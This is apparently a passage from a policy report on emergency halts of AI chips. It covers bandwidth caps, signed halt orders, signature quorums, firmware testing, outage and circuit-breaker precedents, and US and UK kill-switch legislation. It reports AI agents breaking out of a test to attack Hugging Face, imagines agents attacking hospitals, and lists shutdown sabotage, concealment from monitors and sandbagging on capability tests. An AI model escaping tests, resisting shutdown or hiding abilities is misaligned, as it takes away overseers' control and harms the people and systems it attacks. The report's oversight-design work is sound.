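Restricting chips' connections harms services the least for a given slowdown in training, because the adjustments that chips exchange during training are much larger than the text that goes in and out of a finished model. In an example based on Llama 3, Scher and Thiergart divide the chips into groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group but only one megabit (125 kilobytes) a second to the outside.

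In an ordinary training run, each group would have to send about 131 gigabytes a second. Scher and Thiergart assume that a determined developer could cut this rate 10,000-fold by compressing the data and exchanging it less often. Each group would still have to send 13 megabytes a second, about 100 times the limit. Text inference can continue because it needs at most 85 kilobytes a second for each group, which is under the limit.

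In this example, loading the Llama 3 model into a group's memory at that speed would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would allow fast connections occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. During an emergency, a service whose model was already loaded could keep running, but a group that crashed might have to wait up to two days to reload. Better methods of training over slow connections would weaken the restriction.

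Scher and Thiergart would enforce the bandwidth limit with special network switches that inspectors could check. This suits a lasting agreement better than a sudden halt, because someone has to install the switches first. Governed chips might not need the switches. In Petrie and Aarne's design, the permission that lets two chips exchange data can include a bandwidth limit, which the authority could tighten when it issued new permissions.

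Saving a checkpoint before stopping protects an innocent developer from losing work. Suppose a run on 16,000 chips saves a checkpoint every hour. A sudden halt destroys half an hour's work on average, which costs $16,000 in rent at $2 a chip per hour. If nine out of ten orders halt an innocent developer, as in the break-even example, the expected loss is $14,400. Delay costs an expected $100,000 an hour in that example, so it is worth waiting up to about nine minutes for the checkpoint.

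A guilty developer would gain a newer copy of the forbidden model. The guarantee processor could prevent this by encrypting the checkpoint so that only the halted chips can read it. Petrie and colleagues describe this kind of protection for model weights in general.

Only the last two measures are much use against AI agents that are attacking other systems. The agents' commands are mostly text, so a limit of one megabit a second would hardly hinder them. The agents may also do serious damage in the minutes that a service takes to finish its current requests, which is a reason to stop them at once.

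### The break-even delay for 2% of the fleet

Suppose the order covers 20,000 chips, 2% of the fleet, which is enough for the 16,000-chip run and some spares. If a fault stops them all for 24 hours, it costs $960,000 instead of $48 million. With the other figures unchanged, the break-even delay falls from 4.3 hours to about five minutes:

*T\** = 0.01 × $960,000 × 0.9 / $100,000 = 0.086 hours.

Even a ten-minute canary stage would not be worthwhile, because it would cost about $17,000 in delay and the expected loss from faults is only $9,600.

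This result assumes that a fault stays inside the selected group. But the part of the order that selects the chips (the selector) can be wrong, and the order may then stop the whole fleet. The next table adds that risk, assuming that the whole fleet would be down for 24 hours and that staging would prevent 90% of the damage.

| Chance that the order stops the whole fleet | Break-even delay |
|---|---|
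| None | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 5,000 | 10 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 31 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 4.4 hours |

One selector error in 5,000 orders doubles the expected loss. At one error in 100 orders, the authority needs to test a targeted order for as long as an order to everyone.

The outage may be shorter if the selector is the only thing wrong. The chips would have halted as ordered, so they could still accept a correction. If they were all running again after an hour, the error would cost $2 million instead of $48 million. With a one-in-100 chance of such an error, the break-even delay would be 16 minutes.

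### How selection fails

If 1% of a company's entries in the register are out of date, a list of 20,000 chips includes 200 that now belong to somebody else and may omit a similar number that the company has recently bought. Using only the omitted chips, the company would need about 100 times as long to continue the training run. Those chips would be more dangerous if the company already had a finished model. Meta ran its largest Llama 3 model on 16 chips, so 200 could run 12 copies of a model that size. A halt to inference therefore needs a much more complete list than a halt to training.

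Some chips may not be in the register, so a halt order can't list them. *International Security Applications* describes a "missing chips problem", in which a government hides chips and says it has lost them. Licences are more useful here, because the authority can refuse to renew the licence of any chip that inspectors don't find at its registered site. Neither halt orders nor licences work on older chips and consumer graphics cards that have no guarantee processor.

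A training run spread over several sites can continue after a halt at one of them. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run. If a 16,000-chip run is divided equally among four sites and the authority knows of only one, the other 12,000 chips can continue and finish three days of remaining work in four.

The logs could reveal the other sites. Each chip's log lists every chip that has contributed to its data, so an order could cover all chips whose logs include a particular chip at the known site. However, the identifiers in Petrie and Aarne's logs change whenever a chip restarts. The authority would need a way to match them to actual chips, or to get the current identifiers from an inspector at the known site.

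On a shared cluster, a halt order can also stop chips that aren't part of the forbidden run. Suppose the run uses 16,000 of the 50,000 chips at a cloud data centre, and the authority can't tell which ones. Halting the whole site idles the other 34,000 chips, which costs $68,000 an hour in lost rent. Each hour of delay is expected to cost $100,000, so the authority should halt the whole site first and then release the other customers' chips as it identifies them. If those chips ran services worth more than their rent, it might be better to spend an hour finding the right chips before halting anything.

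Halting everything connected to a suspect chip can also halt too much. Some network switches process data as well as passing it on, and Petrie and Aarne would give these switches their own guarantee processors. If two customers' jobs share such a switch, an order to halt everything connected to a chip in one job might also halt the other.

The worst selector error is an empty selector that chips read as "all chips". The mistake is easy to make because in many databases a search with no conditions returns every record. The database query behind Cloudflare's November 2025 outage had a similar flaw. A chip with old firmware could also apply a complete order too broadly if it skipped a condition it didn't recognise, such as a new type of workload.

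Designers can prevent both errors with strict rules about which orders a chip accepts. An empty selector should match no chips, and a chip should reject any order containing a condition it can't interpret. Stopping the whole fleet should require a separate instruction that nobody can produce by leaving a field blank. These rules make missed halts more likely, but the authority would soon notice that nothing had stopped and could send a corrected order.

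An order with a signed list of chips could also state how many chips it covers, and each guarantee processor could reject the order if that number didn't match the length of the list. This would catch a list that was cut short or accidentally merged with another. It wouldn't catch a complete list of the wrong company's chips, so somebody would still have to compare the list with the register before signing.

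### A cap on how many chips one order can stop

A cap limits the damage from selector errors that these checks miss. For example, an ordinary halt order might be limited to 5% of the fleet, or 50,000 chips. A day's outage from the largest selector error would then cost $2.4 million instead of $48 million. If the chance of such an error were one in 100, the break-even delay for the 2% order would fall from 4.4 hours to 18 minutes.

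A guarantee processor can't detect how many other chips have received the same order, so each chip must be able to check the cap on its own. The authority could divide the fleet into 100 groups of 10,000 chips and require every order to name the groups it covers. A chip would reject an order that named no groups or more than five. The groups should follow cluster boundaries, or the chips in one run might be spread over too many groups for a single order to cover. Each licence could include the chip's current group number.

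The cap would not contain a fault that crashed machines while they were reading the message, as CrowdStrike's did. To limit such a fault, the authority should deliver the order only to the selected sites, instead of broadcasting it to every chip and relying on most of them to ignore it.

A limit on each order also does not prevent officials from sending several. Three orders of five groups each could stop 15% of the fleet. The cap should therefore also apply to the total over a period such as a day. The equipment that each government uses to sign orders could track this total and stop signing once it reached 5%.

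Larger halts would need a larger quorum. If five governments hold keys, three signatures might be enough to halt up to 5% of the fleet, and anything larger might need all five. Wider approval also makes abuse harder. *International Security Applications* warns that a government could use a power to restrict particular users' chips for its own interests, and recommends involving several states. But a 5% cap offers little protection against such abuse, because one company's chips may be well under 5% of the fleet.

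Suppose an emergency is larger than the cap. AI agents running on 120,000 chips, 12% of the fleet, are attacking hospitals and doing $1 million of harm an hour. Three governments are ready to sign, but getting all five signatures will take two hours.

If the authority waits for the full order, the agents do $2 million of harm. It can instead halt 50,000 chips immediately and the other 70,000 two hours later, which reduces the harm to about $1.2 million if harm is proportional to the number of chips running. The reduction will be smaller if the operator can move the most damaging agents to the remaining chips. So if the authority can identify which chips are running those agents, the first order should cover them.

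The cap could be looser for milder measures. Three signatures might be enough to make 20% of the fleet refuse new jobs. The authority could then prevent the agents from starting new copies on the other 70,000 chips while it waited. Mistakenly ordering this would do less harm than mistakenly ordering a full halt, because existing work would continue.

In this example, the cap adds about $1.2 million of harm to the emergency, but it saves $45.6 million whenever it confines a day-long selector error to 5% of the fleet. The cap is therefore worthwhile unless emergencies of this kind are more than about 40 times as common as errors that would otherwise stop every chip.

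The comparison reverses for much greater harms. If the agents did $1 billion of damage an hour, the two-hour wait would cost about $1.2 billion even with the first 50,000 chips halted. The cap would then be worthwhile only if fleet-wide selector errors were at least 26 times as common as such emergencies. Requiring all five signatures would also let a single government block the larger halt indefinitely. If only four were required, the halt could still go ahead if one government refused or didn't answer.

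## Emergency rules installed and tested in advance

Engineers who write a halt order during an emergency must also test it then, while the harm continues. In the break-even example, cutting the chance of a faulty order from 1% to 0.1% shortens the longest worthwhile delay from 4.3 hours to 26 minutes. A dormant rule can lower that chance because engineers write and test it months earlier, when delay does almost no harm.

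### From first draft to activation

Take a rule that stops all training on the selected chips but leaves inference running. The authority could prepare and use it as follows:

1. Engineers write the rule as part of the guarantee processor's firmware, and experts from each government review the code.
2. Operators install the firmware through an ordinary staged rollout. For now, the rule only waits for an activation message.
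3. Engineers switch the rule on, first on test chips and then on small groups of working chips. They correct any faults through further staged updates.
4. In an emergency, a quorum signs an activation message. It contains the number of the rule, the chips it covers, an expiry time and a serial number.
5. Each guarantee processor checks the signatures, confirms that the serial number is new and that the message covers its own chip, and switches on the rule.

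With three ordinary 64-byte signatures, the message would be about 250 bytes, plus any list of individual chips. The serial number prevents anyone from replaying a genuine message months later. Each test message must name the chips it covers, or somebody could stop other chips by forwarding it to them.

The third step is essential because the second shows only that the rule is harmless while inactive. The faulty code behind the CrowdStrike outage and Google's June 2025 outage had also passed through staged releases while dormant.

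Advance work reduces some risks much more than others:

| Risk | What the authority can do beforehand | What remains on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the rule's code | Find most faults in tests | Faults that no test triggered |
| New chips, firmware or workloads | Repeat the tests after each change | Changes since the last test |
| Wrong rule or wrong chips | Fix the message format and permitted values | Human error in filling in the message |
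| Too few signatures | Hold drills with the signatories | Absence or disagreement |
| Operator blocks the message | Issue short licences | Chips run until their licences expire |
| No rule fits the emergency | Prepare several rules | A halt that is too broad, or a new rule |

Suppose four-fifths of the 1% risk comes from the rule's code and the rest from mistakes in the message. If tests remove nine-tenths of the code faults, the chance of a faulty halt falls to 0.28% and the break-even delay falls to 1.2 hours. A ten-minute canary stage would still be worthwhile, because it would cost $17,000 in delay and would prevent $54,000 of expected damage if it caught 40% of serious faults. It might catch more than 40%, because most of the remaining risk is in the message, and a message that covers the wrong chips has immediately visible effects.

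Installing the rule also creates a new danger, because a thief with a quorum of keys could stop the fleet within minutes. Without the rule, the thief would first have to write working firmware and get operators to install it.

### Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025

Cloudflare's killswitch resembled a dormant rule because engineers had built it in advance and used it successfully before. It still caused the outage of 5 December 2025, when they first applied it to an "execute" rule, which runs a second set of rules.

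Cloudflare's engineers responded to the React flaw by raising the amount of each request that the firewall holds in memory during its checks from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte (Cloudflare, 2025). They released this change gradually. But an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so they turned the tool off through a separate system that sends changes to every server within seconds.

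The tool relied on an execute rule. When the killswitch skipped that rule, later code looked for results that didn't exist, and the servers sent visitors error pages instead of websites.

The change went out at 08:47 UTC and reached the whole network a minute later. Automatic alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50. Engineers reversed the change at 09:11, and all traffic had recovered by 09:12. The instant system that spread the fault removed it in about a minute, so most of the 25 minutes passed before engineers used that system to reverse the change.

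The fault affected only customers who were on an older version of Cloudflare's software and also used its managed set of firewall rules. These customers accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP (web) traffic, and almost every request to their sites failed. The bug had been in the old code for many years. The newer version, written in the programming language Rust, did not have it.

Successful uses of the killswitch had not revealed the bug because none of them involved an execute rule. An authority could likewise test a halt many times on ordinary training runs and miss a bug that appears only on another kind of workload, so each combination of halt and workload needs its own test.

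The number of combinations to test grows quickly. The fast-path example had 120, from four instructions, five chip models and six firmware versions. With eight kinds of workload, such as training, inference and scientific simulation, there are 960. If engineers test each of these at five moments, such as while the chips are saving a checkpoint or exchanging data, there are 4,800.

Running all the tests would still be affordable. If each test occupied a cluster of 64 chips for ten minutes, the whole set would take 51,200 chip-hours and cost about $102,000 in rent at $2 per chip-hour. Making sure the list is complete is harder. Engineers could generate it automatically from the code, so that a new type of workload could not enter the firmware without a matching test.

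They could also reduce the number of combinations with a simpler halt. A rule that stops training but allows inference has to distinguish between the two, whereas a rule that blocks all data in and out of the chip works the same way for any workload. The simpler rule is a useful fallback if the selective one fails, though it would also cut off users.

Cloudflare now has tools to catch this kind of mistake at two points. Its gradual release system, Snapstone, can handle control flags like the one behind the outage, so Cloudflare can test an off switch on a few servers before using it everywhere. The company has also written coding rules based on past incidents, and AI reviewers apply them to all its code. One rule requires services to check that the systems they depend on are in an expected state before processing anything.

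### A programme of tests

Simulation is the cheapest way to start testing. Engineers can run the guarantee processor's firmware on ordinary computers, feed it recorded or invented traffic, and try every combination after each change to the code. But a simulation may miss faults that depend on the physical chip, such as a power surge when thousands of processors stop together.

The next tests should use single chips and small clusters of every chip model still in service. Engineers need to check that a chip stops, stays stopped if the operator restarts it, accepts a second order, resumes work when the authority lifts the halt, and loads its last checkpoint correctly.

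Neither kind of test covers everything customers do with their chips, so the authority also needs to halt a small, rotating share of the working fleet. It could select 0.1% of the fleet at random each day, or 1,000 chips in a fleet of a million, which would test each chip about once every 2.7 years. Testing every chip monthly with a ten-minute halt would cost $4 million a year in rent. That would be worthwhile if it prevented one 24-hour outage of the whole fleet, costing $48 million, every 12 years.

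The actual loss would be higher, because stopping one chip interrupts its whole training run. The authority could reduce the disruption by testing entire clusters just after they save a checkpoint. It should still run some tests at less convenient moments, since a real halt could come at any time. Each test order should expire automatically after ten minutes to limit the damage if it reaches the wrong chips.

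A dishonest operator might let test messages through and block the real one. To prevent this, the authority could encrypt both kinds so that they look the same until they are inside the guarantee processor. The operator would then have to block every message to stop the real one, and the authority would notice the missing test results.

The last kind of test is an exercise for the people involved. It might begin with an invented report of a dangerous training run. Investigators would trace the chips, officials would decide what to do, and signatories would find their keys, perhaps in the middle of the night. The exercise would end with a real halt and restart on a test cluster. It would show how long each step takes, which the authority needs to know to judge whether faster delivery would help.

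Cloudflare held an exercise of this sort on 7 April 2026. More than 200 people took part, after small teams had practised separately. Before the company's reforms, only a handful of employees had emergency access during a network failure, and they could reach few of the tools they needed. Cloudflare has since built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services, and the drill let engineers practise using them under pressure. A new communications team also rehearsed giving customers regular updates. Cloudflare's announcement does not include response times, so the drill is better evidence that a large exercise is practical than that the new procedures are fast.

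US stock exchanges have a longer record of testing emergency halts. Their market-wide circuit breakers stop all trading when share prices fall by a set percentage in a day. The exchanges' data services run tests four times a year, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges and trading firms wrote together.

In 2019, the exchanges prepared their first test of reopening the morning after the most severe kind of halt, which closes the market for the rest of the day. They discovered that their reopening plans differed and that one data service would have rejected the day's closing prices if they arrived during a halt. They fixed both problems before a halt of that severity had ever occurred.

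### How often to test

Safety engineers have a standard way to estimate how often a device needs testing if it normally does nothing, such as an emergency valve. The device may break without anyone noticing until the next test. Let λ be the rate of such hidden failures and τ the time between tests. At time *t* after a successful test, the chance that the device has failed is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), which is close to λ*t* when λ*t* is small. The chance rises from zero just after one test to about λτ just before the next, so the average chance of failure on demand is

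λτ/2.

If λ is 0.02 a year, about one device in 50 fails each year. The average chance that a chip keeps running after a halt order is then 1% with yearly tests and 0.08% with monthly tests. In a halt of 20,000 chips, that is about 200 chips with yearly tests and about 17 with monthly ones.

The formula assumes that each test finds every fault and that repairs are quick. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from the British safety regulator HSE, adds that the formula applies only if real demands come at most once a year and at most twice as often as tests. The example then considers tests that find only some faults. If a monthly simulated halt finds 80% of a chip's hidden faults and only a yearly real halt finds the rest, the average chance of failure is 0.8 × 0.083% + 0.2 × 1%, or about 0.27%. Three-quarters of that comes from faults the monthly test misses.

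Backup devices help greatly if they fail independently. With two devices, either of which can stop the chip, the average chance that both have failed is (λτ)²/3, or about 0.013% with yearly tests. But a single cause may disable both. In an example from Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a system has three devices and needs at least two of them to work. A tenth of each device's failures come from a cause that disables all three, and these shared failures account for about 87% of the system's total chance of failure.

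The problem is worse for governed chips because they may all run the same firmware. If each chip in a 16,000-chip training run has an independent 1% chance of ignoring a halt, about 160 will continue, which is too few to finish training. If there is instead a 1% chance that all the chips share a bug that makes them ignore the halt, the average is still 160, but once in 100 times the entire run continues.

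More frequent tests do little to catch a shared bug. The bug is there from the day operators install the firmware, unlike rust on a valve, which builds up between tests. If the first monthly test misses it, the twelfth will miss it for the same reason under the same conditions. The formula would still predict that monthly tests are 12 times better than yearly ones.

A shared bug is easier to find in one respect, because a single chip can reveal it under the right conditions. The authority should therefore vary the workloads, chip models and timing of its tests instead of only repeating them. It could also keep a second shutdown mechanism that uses different code. For example, a chip that failed to act on an activation message because of a bug would still stop when its licence expired, unless the same bug affected the licence check.

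### Automatic triggers

Somebody must decide that there is an emergency before an activation message is sent. A dormant rule can instead activate automatically when the chip detects a condition that the authority defined in advance. The limit on training computation works this way, so it applies even if the chips are offline and nobody in government knows that the run exists. Because the rule doesn't need a message, the operator cannot prevent the halt by blocking one.

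A trigger can also be more credible than a threat to act later. A company that expects officials to hesitate may continue a dangerous run and lobby them when the run is nearly finished. A fixed limit leaves no last-minute decision to influence. Petrie and colleagues add that a rule normally applies to everyone, so the people who set it cannot easily use it against one company.

Governments or companies could also make the binding commitments that Petrie and colleagues describe, in which owners place a rule on their own chips and cannot remove it for a fixed period. Other parties can verify that the rule is in place before they accept the same restriction. To build trust, the parties could take turns adding the rule to part of their fleets. If they also agreed to renew early, a party that meant to leave would reveal this by not renewing while its old commitment was still in force.

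The main limitation is that a chip can respond only to what it can measure. It can count operations but cannot observe whether a user intends to build a weapon. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could require regular tests of a model's abilities during training and halt training if the score exceeded a threshold. These tests would measure the danger more directly than a count of operations. But a developer might train the model to do badly on them, and preventing that is an unsolved problem.

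Uncertain measurements also cause false triggers. If a trigger checks 1,000 clusters every hour and gives a false alarm once in a million checks, it will halt about nine clusters a year by mistake. Requiring a person to confirm each alarm would prevent many of those halts but slow the response. One compromise is to let the trigger pause a run for an hour while officials decide whether to extend the halt. A false alarm would then waste an hour of computation, and a slow official could not delay the first response.

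A trigger can also become outdated. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a run of 10^26 operations three years from now could produce a model that would need 8 × 10^26 today. The authority therefore has to keep lowering the limit to maintain the same protection. It can do this through ordinary updates, unless the limit is part of a permanent baseline rule set, which users might refuse to update.

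A developer who knows the limit could evade it by stopping just below it or by dividing a model into parts that each stay under it. Keeping the limit secret would mean giving up the open-source design that lets rival governments trust the chips. Petrie and colleagues suggest that developers report basic information about their training runs, so that regulators can look for many similar runs happening at the same time. Officials could then send an activation message to halt work that the automatic limit had missed.

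### Evidence from stock market halts

Stock markets have used automatic halts for decades, but governed chips have never had one. US regulators approved the first market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after shares fell 22.6% in one day the previous October. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close, stops again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%.

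China introduced a tighter version on 1 January 2016. A 5% change in its main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% change closed the market for the day. Jian, Zhu and colleagues report in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* that on 4 January, the first trading day, the index reached the 5% trigger at 1:12 p.m. and the 7% trigger at 1:33 p.m., minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January, it reached them at 9:42 and 9:58 a.m. China suspended the system from the next day, after four trading days. BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, reported that week that the securities regulator had conceded that the halts amplified the market's swings.

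One explanation is the "magnet effect", in which investors who fear being trapped by a halt sell before it begins and so push the price towards the trigger. Jian and colleagues tested for this with second-by-second prices of Chinese index futures. Sudden price jumps became more likely as the index approached the trigger. This did not happen in an earlier period without circuit breakers, even though the index moved far enough to have triggered one. However, they found no increase in ordinary volatility near the trigger, and their evidence covers only four days with the rule in force. Not every study of the Chinese halts has found a magnet effect.

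Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, found signs of the effect in the United States too. In their mathematical model, prices become more volatile as the market nears a halt. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that data on S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 showed a similar pattern. Chen told Vereckey that regulators should set wider triggers in markets that are normally more volatile. Chen also said that the price level alone is probably a poor trigger, and would look for direct evidence that trading had become disorderly.

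The United States had four halts in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. All were at the 7% level, and three came within six minutes of the market's opening. The procedure worked well. More than 9,000 stocks and similar securities stopped trading on time, and officials and exchanges were on a shared call before each halt began. A few options continued to trade, and the exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 of those trades. Every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes after each halt ended.

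It is much less clear whether the halts calmed investors. The MWCB Working Group concluded that they did, and saw no sign of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. The SEC was more cautious in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), which made the rules permanent. It agreed that the halts had worked mechanically and had not appeared to harm the market, but found the evidence of a calming effect inconclusive. Prices usually swing most at the start of the day and then settle, so they might have steadied without a halt.

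Other studies of the same four days are also mixed. The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders held back just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect, though its members have an interest in the reputation of circuit breakers. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices were more volatile immediately after trading resumed, but investors bought more of the worst-hit shares. Chen saw no obvious signs of market dysfunction before the halts and thought they might have been unnecessary.

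The older US rules show more clearly how triggers become outdated. The first trigger was a fall of 250 points in the Dow Jones index, which was 12% when regulators approved it in 1988. By July 1996, share prices had risen and 250 points was only 4.5%. Regulators raised the trigger to 350 points in early 1997, but by October that was also just 4.5%. On 27 October, the index fell 350 points and trading stopped for half an hour. When trading resumed, the index fell another 200 points, which closed the market for the day. The industry concluded that neither fall had justified a halt.

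The exchanges then switched to percentages and set the lowest trigger at 10%. In May 2010, the market fell about 9% within minutes and recovered without a halt, so regulators lowered the trigger to 7%. Since 2022, the exchanges have had to review the rules after every halt and whenever the market falls more than 5%. A chip authority could review its computation limit whenever a training run came within, say, 30% of it, instead of waiting until the limit stopped one.

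The magnet effect is probably a smaller danger for a limit on each training run than for a stock market, because one developer's computation does not use up another's allowance. In a stock market, each investor's sales bring the halt closer for everyone, which gives the others a reason to sell sooner. The danger would return if all training were halted once the whole fleet of chips had done a certain amount of computation, because every developer would then want to finish before the others triggered the halt.

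## Who can order a halt, how long it lasts and how chips restart

An activation message that can reach every chip in 20 minutes is of little use if its signatures take two days to collect. The authority could collect them faster by requiring fewer, but then fewer dishonest officials or stolen keys could stop chips that should keep running.

### How many signatures to require

Suppose seven governments hold signing keys. Each has an 80% chance of signing a justified order within 15 minutes, independently of the others. The chance that exactly *i* of them sign is C(7, *i*) × 0.8^*i* × 0.2^(7 − *i*), where C(7, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* governments from seven. Adding up the cases with at least *k* signatures gives the chance that a quorum of *k* succeeds:

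| Quorum | Chance of success within 15 minutes | Keys a thief needs | Refusals that block an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 99.5% | 3 | 5 |
| 4 of 7 | 96.7% | 4 | 4 |
| 5 of 7 | 85.2% | 5 | 3 |
| 6 of 7 | 57.7% | 6 | 2 |
| 7 of 7 | 21.0% | 7 | 1 |

The larger quorum adds little expected cost if the missing governments are only slow. If each of them has another 15 minutes and another 80% chance of signing, a quorum of five succeeds 99.8% of the time. In the break-even example, where an hour of delay costs an expected $100,000, requiring five signatures instead of three adds only about $3,600 to the expected cost of an emergency. Refusals are more serious because waiting doesn't help, and any three governments can block an order that needs five signatures.

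The larger quorum is much harder to steal. If a thief has an independent 1% chance of holding each key, the chance of holding at least three is about one in 29,000, and the chance of holding at least five is about one in 480 million.

Both calculations assume that failures at one government are independent of failures at the others. If all seven governments use the same signing device, one flaw in it could expose every key. If there is a 5% chance that a network failure cuts off all seven at once, a quorum of three succeeds only 94.6% of the time. Lowering the quorum further barely helps, and a backup telephone line would help more.

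The basic arrangement in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* requires every approver to sign each new rule. This makes it difficult for one group to use the rules for its own political ends. But changes take longer as the number of approvers grows, and no rule passes until the government least worried about the risk agrees. These drawbacks may be acceptable for a rule that will last for years, but an emergency order that needed all seven signatures would fail to get them within the first 15 minutes four times out of five.

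Petrie and Aarne's lower threshold for changing a setting within a fixed range could be adapted to halts. All seven governments could approve a dormant rule and the limits on its use in advance, and let a smaller number activate it. Large states might still object. *International Security Applications* expects them to insist on a veto over new rules, because without one, other states could, for example, slow down a type of chip that mainly one country uses. A halt power without a veto would be easier to accept if each halt were small and brief.

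### Few signatures for a short halt, more for a long one

For example, three signatures might be enough to stop up to 5% of the fleet for 24 hours. Stopping more chips, or for longer, would take five signatures. With a fleet of a million chips that rent for $2 an hour, three governments could waste at most $2.4 million with one order. If three signatures could stop every chip indefinitely, a wrongful order would cost $48 million a day until somebody reversed it.

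The other governments can use the 24 hours to examine the evidence, though that may be barely enough time. In July 2026, even with full access to its own records, OpenAI took about a day after its first alert to connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

The halted work resumes unless five governments sign an extension before the time runs out. Three governments friendly to the developer could therefore end any halt after a day by not signing. If a halt instead continued until five governments voted to end it, three governments could keep a rival's chips idle indefinitely. Expiry is the better default as long as most orders halt innocent developers, as nine out of ten do in the break-even example.

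Three governments might also try to sign a new 24-hour order every day. To prevent this, each guarantee processor could record the last halt and reject another three-signature order for 30 days. Halting the same chips again in that period would then require five signatures, even in a real emergency.

Four governments would be a sensible quorum for lifting a halt early. If three governments order a halt and the other four think it a mistake, the four could end it at once. If five have signed an extension, at least two of them would have to change their minds before the halt could be lifted early.

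FlexHEG's rule sets would also expire and could be extended, but unlike extending a halt, extending them would keep the chips running. In the basic arrangement, each rule set expires after perhaps three months, and the chips lock if no new one has replaced it. If the approvers cannot all agree on new rules, a majority can extend the old ones.

A government might publicly join the other four in extending a halt and then secretly help sign a release for its own data centre. *International Security Applications* suggests keeping each government's signing key inside its own guarantee processor, which would number every signature and prevent conflicting ones. The details still need research.

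### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult two other officials before ordering a shutdown, but the Secretary could order it even if both disagreed.

The Secretary can act once a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

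- an AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something its developer or operator did not intend, and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- it conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

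Two of these, and interference with a shutdown, require no damage beyond the behaviour itself. The Secretary can therefore order a halt early in some emergencies. But if evaluators found a dangerous ability in a model that had not yet misbehaved, the Secretary would have to wait.

It is also unclear whether the July attack would have qualified. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) cites that attack as a reason for the bill. Yet the definition excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke out. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. A court might have to decide, and the bill would be clearer if it covered systems that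 escape from tests.

The Act leaves room for measures milder than a full shutdown. Any order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. When writing the rules on what companies must be able to do, the Secretary must consider milder measures, such as slowing a system down, cutting its share of computing power, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. Because the Secretary only has to consider the milder measures, the final rules might include none of them.

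A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and must obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. An innocent company might wait a week for its first answer. If the order idled 20,000 chips, that week would cost $6.7 million in rent, and the bill provides no compensation. The company also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

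The penalty for defying an order is up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. That is about what 417,000 chips earn in a day at $2 an hour each, so a company ordered to halt more chips than that might lose less by paying the fine than by obeying. The Attorney General could also sue, and a company would find it harder to treat a judge's order as a business expense.

The Act applies to companies that offer an AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The system must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. A company that was training its first model and had sold nothing would not be covered, however large the training run. For companies it covers, the bill lists stopping inference, cutting off users and shutting the system down, but doesn't mention halting a training run.

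The bill requires companies to maintain the ability to shut a system down, and officials to check after an order that the company carried it out, but it doesn't require anyone to test the shutdown beforehand. Regular drills would find defects earlier. The gap is made worse by another clause, under which a violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company could discover during an emergency that its kill switch didn't work, and have a month to fix it without penalty.

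The bill also sets no end date for an order and no conditions for restarting. It does require the company to preserve the model's weights and activity records, which investigators will need. Someone will then have to keep the preserved weights from being used again.

### Amendment NC12 in the UK

British MPs proposed a power that includes more of these preparations. The UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), amendment NC12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would allow regulations that let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or of AI systems that it runs. The Labour MP Alex Sobel put the amendment forward. Computer Weekly reported that 11 MPs supported it and that the government had not endorsed it.

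The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure in an important network, and that this failure posed a catastrophic risk. The minister could act before a catastrophe happened, but only if the AI system was already available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. An unreleased model would not qualify, nor would a training run that broke a limit without compromising any network.

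| | AI Kill Switch Act | Amendment NC12 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two others | Secretary of State |
| What can be shut down | AI systems | AI systems or whole data centres |
| Secure channel for orders | Not mentioned | Required |
| Regular exercises | Not mentioned | Required |
| Review before restart | Not mentioned | Required |
| Report to the legislature | Required, with no deadline | Within seven days, followed by a debate |
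| Automatic expiry | None | None |

The preparations under NC12 would apply to data centres that train models as well as those that run finished ones. Operators would have to install whatever equipment a shutdown requires, and hold exercises to show that they can receive an order safely and carry it out. Operators need a secure channel to confirm that an urgent call to switch off a data centre comes from the minister. After a shutdown, the operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before resuming work.

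If an operator failed to comply, regulations could let officials enter and switch the systems off themselves. The operator could then apply to the High Court, which could cancel or change the requirements and award compensation.

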